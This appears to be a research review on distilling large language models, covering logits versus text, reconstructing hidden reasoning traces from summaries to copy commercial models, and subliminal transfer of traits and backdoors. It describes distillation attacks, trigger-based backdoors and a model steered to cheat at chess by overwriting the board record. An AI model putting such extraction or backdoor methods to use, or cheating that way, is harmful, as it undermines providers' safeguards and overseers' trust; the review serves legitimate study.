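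In the larger experiment, prediction and skill again diverged, this time with the text held fixed. A student with 3 billion parameters that trained on top-12 lists predicted text worse than one with no teacher, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.37. Yet it scored higher on a set of standard tests, 56.6 against 55.6, and the gap widened to 3.2 points after both had learned to follow instructions. When another model graded their written answers, the top-12 student scored lower, 58.0 against 60.2.

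Other studies report that students lose almost nothing when trained on a moderately long list of the teacher's top scores. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) found nearly identical training curves for students trained on the teacher's top 100 scores and students trained on its full output. Khanbayov and Kurban collected conflicting results and tried to predict in which settings a shortened list would hurt the student, but their prediction failed.

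They did find that the loss from using a short list depends heavily on the teacher's certainty. In one experiment, where the teacher was fairly sure of the next token, the divergence was 0.45 for students trained on top-100 lists and 0.42 for students trained on the full vocabulary. Where it was unsure, the figures were 4.03 and 0.59. The top 100 tokens hold nearly all the probability in the first case but leave out much of it in the second. In a different set of runs, the choice of models mattered more than the length of the list. Changing the teacher or student altered the divergence by a factor of up to 1.9, while going from 64 to 1,024 tokens altered it by a factor of 1.1.

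The extra scores have made less difference to skill at a task. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) tested this on six text-adventure games. The teacher's prompt included a record of earlier attempts at each game, and the student had to learn to play as well without the record. Students trained on the teacher's written moves gained 84.2% of the advantage the record gave, compared with 82.0% for students that also matched the teacher's full distribution at every token of those moves. Matching the full distribution helped in one game and hurt slightly in most of the others, so it gave no clear benefit overall.

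Several more comparisons come from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores the tokens, so every student needs some scores. The simplest version uses one number per position, the teacher's log-probability for the token that the student wrote. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared this with lists of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens on mathematics problems. Only the one-token list did clearly worse. It always contains the student's most probable token, while the tokens that the student writes are sampled and cover the other likely options over time.

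Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, also found that one score per position did as well as 16. Training with either signal raised their 4-billion-parameter student from 21.8% to 40.7% on seven mathematics tests, where its teacher scored 47.7%. A method that combined the two signals, using the student's own token to correct for the missing tail, reached 45.1%. The 16 scores therefore did contain useful information, but ordinary top-k training lost the benefit by ignoring the tail. Meng and colleagues found that testing the full vocabulary would take too many computing resources. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) did test it, on another 4-billion-parameter model, and reported higher scores with the full vocabulary, at 84.1 against 82.1 on one measure and 60.0 against 57.3 on another.

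These experiments differ too much in models and tasks to give a single figure for how much scores add to text. But where the text was the same, full distributions either gave no clear benefit or added a few points, so most of the 40-point gap between full logits and written solutions in Nie and colleagues' experiment probably came from the solutions. A provider that removes scores from its answers therefore takes away only a modest aid to learning, since the text is the main one and remains available.

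### Learning from text alone

A distiller who gets only text usually fine-tunes the student to reproduce the teacher's answers. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the standard baseline for copying commercial models such as GPT-5 or Claude. A known weakness of this method is that the student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues varied who wrote the training text and kept the rest of the training the same. Students with 0.6 billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher on average when they trained on their own writing, and 3.6 points higher when the training used long answers. Training on the student's own output doesn't always work better. In two games from the text-adventure experiment, training on the teacher's moves passed on 97% and 98% of the teacher's advantage, while a method based on the student's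 moves passed on 9% and less than 1%. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* suggests that the student rarely tried the good moves, so the teacher had little chance to reward them.

Those methods still used the teacher's probabilities, but some newer versions don't. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers that the network classified as the teacher's. Their student, the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers. It also consistently beat students trained only to imitate the teacher's text.

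Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher compare its own solutions with the student's attempts and write criteria for a good answer. The teacher then marked the attempts against those criteria, and the student learned from the marks. On four mathematics competitions, the student scored 15.6% before this training and the teacher scored 56.5%. The table shows how much of that gap each method closed.

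| Method | Access to the teacher | Student's final score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's solutions | Text | 17.3% | 4% |
| Scoring the student's attempts with the teacher's logits | Logits | 32.8% | 42% |
| Marking the attempts against written criteria | Text | 45.9% | 74% |

Here a text-only method beat a logit method by a wide margin, although again the two passed on different information, since the marks gave the teacher's assessment of whole solutions and the logits gave its scores for single tokens. Hong and colleagues found that the teacher's likelihoods were a poor guide in their case. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt, the teacher assigned the higher likelihood to the correct one only about 35% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They think it favoured fluent but flawed reasoning over correct solutions in an unfamiliar style. *Rethinking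 On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports 73% and 75% with other teachers, using a slightly different measure that compares the teacher's likelihood with the student's, so the weakness may be specific to some pairs of models.

The marking method also works with a commercial teacher that supplies only text. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the same student's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 24% to 65%. The teacher must do more than supply a set of answers, because it has to write criteria and mark attempts throughout training.

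The 4% for plain imitation is far below the 96% in Nie and colleagues' experiment, where the student was a copy of the teacher's base model and was learning school problems that the teacher had learned through brief fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues' student was much smaller than its teacher and was learning competition mathematics. A better teacher does not always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a student with 1.5 billion parameters closed more than 80% of the gap to a teacher of its own size, which was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The student gained nothing from a teacher with 7 billion parameters and slightly higher test scores. Access does not explain the difference, because both teachers provided the same kind of output scores.

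### Style and skill

Many researchers once doubted that text could pass on much skill. The best-known evidence comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, however many conversations they trained on.

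The students had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explained a reinforcement learning technique with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise in the subject could easily miss such errors.

Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation can work on a narrow task. A student trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question improved greatly on that kind and quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy. But they objected to broad imitation, in which a weak model would pick up the whole range of a strong one's abilities from a relatively small sample of its conversations. They thought it unreasonable to expect so little data, perhaps a thousandth of what goes into pretraining, to close the gap, and argued that better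 base models would help more than extra conversations.

Base models have since improved a great deal. Hong and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student could solve a quarter of the problems in a hard mathematics competition before any distillation. It already had much of the necessary knowledge but needed to learn to use it. The recent studies also choose their training material more carefully, using worked solutions to particular kinds of problem, often with the reasoning written out, instead of whatever conversations people have shared. Several also train the student on its own attempts, which none of the 2023 studies did.

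Students' large gains on problems with checkable answers show that they copy more than style. The evidence is weaker against the narrower objection to broad imitation. Nie and colleagues' students learned one kind of mathematics or one kind of programming, much as the successful 2023 student learned one kind of question. Ye and colleagues aimed at general conversation, but they relied on automatic ratings of chat answers, which may favor style as the crowd workers did.

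Learning a teacher's style can also interfere with learning its skill. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) studies models that operate websites and notes that a teacher's text mixes decisions, such as which button to click, with phrasing and tone. A small student trained on the text has to learn both. The student would be unlikely to produce much of the phrasing itself, so part of its training goes into reproducing wording that doesn't affect which button it clicks.

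## How much is protected by hiding a model's reasoning and showing a summary?

A provider that returns only text can still choose how much of the model's reasoning trace to show. Student models learn much less from summaries and answers than from full traces. But researchers have used other models to reconstruct worked reasoning from summaries and answers. Student models trained on the reconstructions gained about half as much as those trained on real traces, and nearly as much in experiments that added reinforcement learning.

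### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A baker who makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 has 26 left. A student model that sees only the question and the answer has to learn to get from one to the other in a single step. A trace includes the intermediate result, 96, and each step is a small prediction that the student may nearly be able to make already. The trace may also contain things a polished answer leaves out, such as a false start or a check that 26 and 70 add up to 96.

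Traces also give a student model far more text to learn from. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used traces from the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the student learns to predict every one of them.

Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained on R1's responses to about 10,000 questions. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, the Qwen model scored 28.3% before training, 43.7% after training on R1's reasoning traces and answers, and 21.6% after training on the answers alone.

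Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a better model's outputs make a student worse, even when the answers are correct. Qwen's score also fell on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already tuned it for that test, so further training could easily make it worse.

### Why providers show summaries

Providers want to stop competitors from copying their models' skills, and they also describe this as a safety measure. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that a reasoning trace can reveal information withheld from the answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillers have released highly capable models without matching safeguards, which could lead to serious harm in biology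 and cybersecurity. Distillers seem to want the reasoning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that another Chinese developer, Moonshot, tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

A summary lets customers follow roughly what the model did, and it can be fairly detailed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini returned summaries with a median length of about 592 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's billed token counts to work out the length of the hidden traces, which were typically about four times as long.

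OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, first by imitation and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students given exact traces did better than those given high-level summaries.

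O'Shei gives no scores, so this account shows which group did better but not how much protection a summary provides. Measuring that would require the students' scores before training as well as after. Suppose students reached 60% with summaries and 65% with traces. Hiding the traces would have removed a fifth of the gain if they had started at 40%, but about 70% of it if they had started at 58%.

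### Traces written from answers and summaries

Zhang and colleagues published scores from before training, so their results allow this comparison. They also tested whether a distiller could work without the real traces. A helper model received each question and R1's answer, plus a summary in some runs, and wrote a trace that could have led to the answer. The student trained on these traces. The helper had learned from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model much weaker than R1, how to write traces. R1 normally shows its full reasoning, so the researchers made their own summaries in the style of GPT-5.4 mini's.

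The table gives the students' scores in per cent. R1 itself scored 87.1% on JEEBench and 91.6% on MATH500.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score before training) | 28.3 | 16.6 | 71.2 | 42.1 |
| Answers | 21.6 | 17.2 | 61.0 | 44.0 |
| Answers and summaries | 24.0 | 18.2 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| Synthetic traces based on answers | 29.7 | 16.3 | 66.4 | 44.8 |
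| Synthetic traces based on answers and summaries | 36.3 | 24.2 | 71.8 | 50.2 |
| R1's real traces | 43.7 | 23.8 | 72.2 | 59.6 |

On JEEBench, real traces raised Qwen's score by 15.4 points, and synthetic traces based on answers and summaries raised it by 8.0, or 52% as much. For Llama on MATH500, synthetic traces produced 46% of the gain from real traces. Llama's gain from real traces on JEEBench was smaller, and synthetic traces reproduced all of it. Real traces raised Qwen's MATH500 score by only one point, which left little gain for synthetic traces to reproduce.

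Most of this gain depended on the summaries. When the helper had only R1's answers, the 52% fell to 9%, the 46% fell to 15%, and Llama's gain on JEEBench disappeared. A provider that returned answers without summaries would have protected nearly all of the gain in this experiment, at least from a distiller whose helper had learned from a weak model.

The results for programming were poorer. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, Qwen rose from 28.9% to 33.2% with real traces and to 30.9% with synthetic ones. Llama started at 13.1% and scored lower with either kind. Zhang and colleagues think the reasoning style of the synthetic traces was suited to mathematics, and that the format of the training text didn't match the format of the test.

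The students also still scored far below their teacher. Even with real traces, Qwen closed only about a quarter of the gap between its original JEEBench score and R1's. Larger collections of synthetic traces might raise a student's score further. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 questions to 80.8% with 15,000.

### The test on a commercial model

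GPT-5.4 mini hides its traces, so that experiment is closer to what a distiller would face. Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before either kind of training, 16.4% after training on the model's answers and summaries, and 52.4% after training on synthetic traces. The synthetic traces therefore added about 10 points. Most of the 36-point gap between the two trained versions comes from the roughly 26 points Llama lost by training on answers and summaries.

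The helper in this case had learned from R1, whose real traces are free to use. Llama scored 59.6% when trained directly on those traces, so a distiller would have done better without GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen did slightly better on MATH500 with the synthetic traces (76.0% against 72.2%), but scored 43.7% on JEEBench with either set.

Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. They expect synthetic traces to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the distiller can see. Their closest test of that situation used the helper that had learned from R1-Distill. After training on this helper's synthetic traces, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench, well above the 19.7% it reached with R1-Distill's own traces but only 3.3 points above its score before training.

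### Copied reasoning or usable reasoning

Synthetic traces can work because explaining a solution is easier than finding one. In one problem given to GPT-5.4 mini, a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), and the task is to find the k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b. The summary lists the steps: compute both vectors, set up a proportion and solve it. The answer supplies the algebra. The vectors are (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), so (k − 3)/10 must equal (2k + 2)/(−4), which gives k = −1/3. The helper only had to connect these steps as if thinking aloud, and it added a check on whether k could be negative.

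This process does not require the helper to reproduce the teacher's actual reasoning. With R1 as the teacher, Zhang and colleagues could compare the synthetic traces with the real ones, using a score that would be 100 if both contained exactly the same tokens. Synthetic traces based on answers and summaries scored 53. A general-purpose model with no training for the task scored 35, although its traces were only about a sixth as long as R1's. The score of 53 is weak evidence that the helper recovered R1's line of thought, because any two solutions to the same problem will share many numbers and technical terms.

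Synthetic traces can be useful without closely matching the real ones. When the helper had learned from R1's traces, some students did slightly better with synthetic traces than with real ones. Llama scored 62.0% on MATH500 with synthetic traces and 59.6% with real ones, even though the helper had seen no summaries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that R1's traces include dead ends and backtracking, while a helper that starts from the answer writes a more direct solution. The difference of 2.4 points on 500 problems could also be due to chance.

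The teacher, R1, still contributes correct results and an outline of the method through its visible text, which the helper could not supply alone. The helper fills in the steps between them. Qwen scored 19.7% on JEEBench after training on R1-Distill's own traces, but 36.3% when a helper that had learned from those traces also had R1's answers and summaries.

Hiding the trace may therefore protect its private contents better than it protects the skill. A real trace can contain parts of a hidden prompt, a safety policy or a customer's confidential information. A helper can't restore details that appear in neither the answer nor the summary, though it may invent plausible ones.

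In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to newer models, using only the models' answers. Three published methods failed to extract any hidden reasoning from their main example, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also describe successful examples with GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3. They don't claim to recover the models' actual reasoning, and treat the synthetic trace as a stand-in that might help train a student.

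*RECAST* shows that a model can write orderly explanations of answers from the latest systems, but it provides no evidence about how much students learn from those explanations. Wang and colleagues checked their system on a single MATH500 problem and left comparisons of students' scores to a later study. Zhang and colleagues had already written traces from a commercial model's answers alone and measured the effect. With traces from a helper that had learned from R1, Qwen reached 41.6% on JEEBench, slightly less than it would have reached with R1's own traces.

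### What further training does to the difference

In all of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training stopped once the student had learned to imitate the traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a serious distiller would continue with reinforcement learning. They say that all earlier studies of this kind, including an evaluation by Anthropic, measured students immediately after distillation. In nearly all of their comparisons, reinforcement learning produced better students than distillation, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone.

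Part of the reason is that distillation and reinforcement learning improve different things. Javaheri and colleagues measured how often a student solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. Distillation helped more when the student had many attempts, while reinforcement learning helped more when it had only one. Distillation seems to widen the range of problems a student can sometimes solve, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably.

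This would explain why imperfect synthetic traces might be good enough. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards correct final answers, however the student reaches them. If synthetic traces get a student to succeed sometimes, later training can make the successful approaches more likely and weaken patterns that lead to mistakes.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The teacher was open, so they could compare synthetic traces with real ones. Their summaries described each step and gave the key results but left out the full derivations. After reinforcement learning, students that started with synthetic traces improved about as much as those that started with real ones. They also used summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and reported gains equivalent to those from full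 hidden traces.

Hiding traces could still increase the computing power needed to copy a model. Reinforcement learning takes more computing power than any other part of training after pretraining, so a distiller who can't do much of it would lose more by not having the full traces. The experiments also used small student models and mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Where checking an answer is slow or a matter of judgement, a distiller would find it harder to use reinforcement learning to make up for a poor start.

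### Weighing the providers' tests against the academic ones

OpenAI's result seems to conflict with this, since its students also had some reinforcement learning and those given exact traces still did better, possibly because OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning. The tasks were also different, and a long coding or security job may involve many decisions that don't appear in either the summary or the finished work.

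OpenAI may also have skipped a step that makes distilling from summaries more effective. O'Shei describes the weaker group as students trained on summaries and doesn't mention a helper that first expanded the summaries into traces. In the experiments with R1, that step raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 24.0% to 36.3%. If OpenAI skipped it, its test overstates how well summaries protect against a distiller who would include it.

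Providers benefit from evidence that full traces make copying much easier, because it helps them justify hiding reasoning from customers who pay for it. Only they can properly test their own current models, since outsiders don't have the real traces to compare with. Academic researchers have the opposite incentive, because a paper about an attack looks stronger when the attack works well, and the 36-point gap for Llama shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

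OpenAI's basic finding is still believable because the academic results agree with it. With R1 as the teacher, both students did better on JEEBench and MATH500 when trained on real traces than on answers and summaries. The two sides disagree about how much of that advantage a distiller can recover with synthetic traces, and they have mostly studied different skills. The evidence that synthetic traces work comes mainly from mathematics, where the answer often includes most of the derivation, while the evidence for protecting exact traces comes from coding and security, where synthetic traces have so far worked poorly or researchers have not tested them.

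A provider could make the reasoning harder to reconstruct by also removing steps from the answer. Javaheri and colleagues point out that this would hurt ordinary users as much as distillers, because a mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of its steps.

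## Which hidden traits, backdoors and safeguards pass to the student?

A student model can pick up traits of its teacher that appear nowhere in the text it trains on. This happens mainly when both started from the same base model, and more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not only its text. But the teacher's refusals of harmful requests mostly don't transfer along with its skills, and distillation often weakens the refusals the student already had.

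### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out any answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, and when its preference came from training instead of a prompt. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

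A second experiment used a small image classifier with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It could recognise digits afterwards, even though it had never trained on them. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Their students classified 55.3% of test images correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

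All thirteen outputs depend on the same hidden layers. Learning the digits changes those layers, which also changes the three extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights can match the extra outputs by changing its own hidden layers in a similar way.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step should have this effect if teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, which both start at 0. Its digit score is 2u + v and its extra output is u + v. Training on digits moves the teacher's weights in proportion to their effect on the digit score, say to u = 0.2 and v = 0.1. The teacher's digit score is now 0.5 and its extra output is 0.3. Training then raises the student's extra output to 0.3 as well. Both weights affect that output equally, so each rises to 0.15, and the student's digit score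 becomes 0.45.

A student with a different base model might use its weights differently. If its digit score were v − 2u, the same training would lower the score to −0.15.

The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let g be the gradient of the extra output, which lists how strongly each weight affects it. The teacher's extra output has moved by about g·Δ, so the student moves its weights by a positive multiple of (g·Δ)g. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is then the same multiple of

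(g·Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change.

This covers only one training step from a shared starting point, and real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora measured how much the direction that best matched the extra outputs overlapped with the direction that best improved digit recognition throughout training. The two directions were almost at right angles, at about 89.6° on average, but the overlap was positive on 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed the small shared part from each step, the students' accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, but the students still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

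For language models, Blank and colleagues propose a more specific explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of values that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In their experiments, a prompt such as "You love cats" acted much like a steering vector, and training a student on numbers written by the prompted model gave the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Cancelling the learned vector in a trained student eliminated more than half of it.

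This explanation also predicts which traits will pass. Of 16 animals, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's stated preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals. The explanation also accounts for the shared-base condition, because different models represent the same concept with different directions. Vectors taken from the open model OLMo made number lists written by Qwen harder to predict, so training on those lists would not push OLMo towards those vectors.

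Two other proposals link the signal to specific parts of the data. The first is that raising the probability of certain number tokens also raises the probability of an animal's name. Schrodi and colleagues then found that the effect persisted without those tokens, and traced it instead to a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different next tokens.

The aligned-gradient and steering-vector explanations are partly compatible, since the student could learn the vector through aligned gradients. The findings conflict on when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues' proof assumes plain gradient descent, but Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to pass on the trait in language models and that a more elaborate optimiser was necessary. They also saw the effect only with low-rank training, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a much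 smaller set of added ones, whereas in the digit experiment the student's own weights were trained directly.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, think the way the student is trained often keeps a trait from passing to it. They could identify the teacher's trait from lists of numbers that had no effect on an ordinary student. When they changed which parts of the student they trained, the trait passed. A student that shows no sign of a trait may still have been trained on data that carries it.

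Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, report that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical to it. Some preferences also carry over from text to images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt, and the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often. Preferences for a colour or a style didn't carry over.

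### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line prompt can easily give a model a liking for owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, and in two cases compared probabilities with text. In each row of the table, the student and teacher shared a base model.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Student's result | For comparison |
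|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an arbitrary function | Top-32 probabilities for unrelated text | R² of 0.38 | Teacher 0.92, linear formula 0.27 |
| Predicting an arbitrary function | The text alone | R² of 0.00 | Teacher 0.92 |
| Counting letters | Text of 11,000 unrelated answers | 59.8% correct | Teacher 95.2%, untrained model 27.3% |
| Answering in French after a female name | Top-32 probabilities for 90,000 number lists | 23.5% in French | Teacher 95.5%, student without the trigger 0.0% |
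| Answering in French after a female name | Text of 4.5 million number lists | 8.5% in French | Student without the trigger 0.0% |
| Cheating at chess | Top-32 probabilities for 100,000 number lists | 58.3% of games | Untrained model 10.9% |

The arbitrary function turned four whole numbers into four others by passing them through a small neural network with random weights. It could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions. The researchers removed digits and task-related words from both the text and the lists of probabilities.

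R² is the share of the variation in the correct answers that a set of predictions accounts for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The student scored 0.38, which was better than the best linear formula, so it had learned part of the function's nonlinear shape. The student that trained on text alone learned nothing about the function, although all its replies had the right format of four whole numbers, which the untrained model produced 0.1% of the time.

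The score of 0.38 was the best of three attempts, each with a different random network. The other two students scored 0.25 and 0.21, slightly below what a linear formula achieves on those networks. Together, the three attempts are good evidence that a student can learn something about an entirely new skill from probabilities, but only the best attempt gives much evidence that it can learn the part a linear formula misses.

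Letter counting passed to the student through text, perhaps because the model could already do it a little. The student reached 59.8% when Dubiński and colleagues trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, which isn't standard practice, and 44.1% without that restriction. A control student trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts stayed at 26.6%.

This experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a student learns a skill through a single steering vector, though one may be enough to explain how it picks up a favourite animal. The best vector the researchers could find for the task raised accuracy to 48.8%, but the model steered with it got no answers right when the count was higher than any in the teacher's training examples. The student got 11.1% of those right.

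In the backdoor test, the teacher answered in French if the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. The number lists contained neither names nor French, yet the three students answered 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of female-name prompts in French. They never did so for male names or for prompts without a name. They also answered in French for female names that the teacher had not trained on, 20.2% of the time on average. But the researchers had kept only the number lists most typical of the teacher and trained only the attention layers. When they trained all the layers, French answers never exceeded 1.0%.

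In the text-only version, the rate peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. This version had only one student, which first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. The amount of text was 50 times the number of lists used with probabilities. That ratio doesn't measure the difference in efficiency, because the two versions used different kinds of teacher and different training settings, and the students trained with probabilities went through their 90,000 lists 16 times, for a total of 1.44 million examples.

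In the chess task, a model played a strong engine that it could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. The teacher, which the researchers had steered towards cheating, won 90.6% of its games, and its students won 43.2%. Students of an unaltered teacher, and of teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself make a model cheat. Each model played only 64 games, though the students' figures are averages over three students. The researchers didn't test whether the tendency would pass through text alone.

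### Probabilities and text on the same prompts

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares access levels more cleanly. Some teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and others had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Students learned from about 3,000 number lists or 3,000 ordinary answers, using either the text or the teacher's 1,000 highest scores at each position. The table gives averages over four students and, for the backdoor, also over four triggers.

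| What the student trained on | Gain on GPQA | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2.2% |
| Text of number lists | 3.2 points | 2.1% |
| Scores for number lists | 1.9 points | 9.9% |
| Text of ordinary answers | 4.8 points | 1.3% |
| Scores for ordinary answers | 4.8 points | 31.0% |

Knowledge of the test passed to students equally well through text and through scores, but the backdoor passed only through scores, reaching 85.5% in one student. Mansurov and colleagues attribute this difference to how often each property affects what the teacher writes. Training on a test slightly changes the teacher's output almost everywhere. A backdoor changes the text only when the trigger appears, so ordinary answers contain almost no sign of it, though the scores may contain faint traces.

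The GPQA result for number lists is weaker than it looks. One student gained 3.5 points from number lists written by a teacher that had trained on the test, but it also gained 2.0 points from the lists of a teacher that hadn't. The difference of 1.5 points is three questions out of 198. With ordinary text answers, the difference between the two teachers was 5.1 points, or ten questions. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

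Mansurov and colleagues conclude that text didn't transmit the backdoor at all in their setup. That is unsurprising with 3,000 examples, since the French backdoor first appeared after 3.4 million. Sampling adds noise, so a faint signal should need far more text to reach the student, and both results fit this. An earlier study, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), found that existing backdoors largely didn't survive distillation, but that an attacker who can guess what data a distiller will use can design one that does.

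Withholding probabilities may do more to keep a student from inheriting hidden traits and backdoors than to keep it from learning skills. That may not help the provider, because a competitor with text-only access is more likely to get the skills without the backdoors.

### Students with a different base model

Most competitors of a company like Anthropic or OpenAI can't train from its base model, because the weights aren't public, so the shared-base condition should block much of this transfer to their models. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a model from another developer, on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the task.

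The condition is less strict than this result suggests. Hu and colleagues cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Closely related models may also be similar enough. Mansurov and colleagues trained one student with 0.6 billion parameters on number lists from a teacher with 1.7 billion. Both were Qwen3 models, but because their sizes differed, they can't have shared starting weights. The student scored 56.3% when its teacher had been trained for a general science test, compared with 47.4% when the lists came from an ordinary teacher.

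The best evidence for transfer between unrelated models comes from Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026). They trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices when an assigned goal conflicted with people's safety. One version avoided the harmful option in 24.9% of test scenarios and the other in 56.3%. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, which had nothing to do with safety, and only correct answers went into the students' training data.

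Students learned the teacher's disposition along with the subject matter. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 28.1% of scenarios after learning from the first teacher and in 51.5% after learning from the second. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 31.0% and 58.7%. Teachers made from a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and Granite students behaved almost the same whichever of those teachers they learned from.

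The two teachers would have chosen different words at about 2% of the positions in the answers. Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Tang and Yen also had a different model rewrite all the answers before training, and the gap remained in every combination they tried. This suggests that the disposition was partly in the wording or content of the answers, where any model could learn it, and not only in patterns specific to one base model. If so, the transfer is more like picking up a teacher's manner than like the owl experiment.

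Taken together, these results suggest different risks for different distillers, although nobody has measured them on commercial models:

- A competitor with its own base model probably won't pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. It may still pick up general dispositions from large numbers of ordinary answers, even if the answers are correct and harmless.
- A distiller who starts from the same open model as the teacher is much more exposed. This could happen when a company fine-tunes an open model and sells access to it. Such a distiller might gain skills that the collected answers never display, and might also acquire backdoors that no inspection of the text would find.

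### Do refusals survive distillation?

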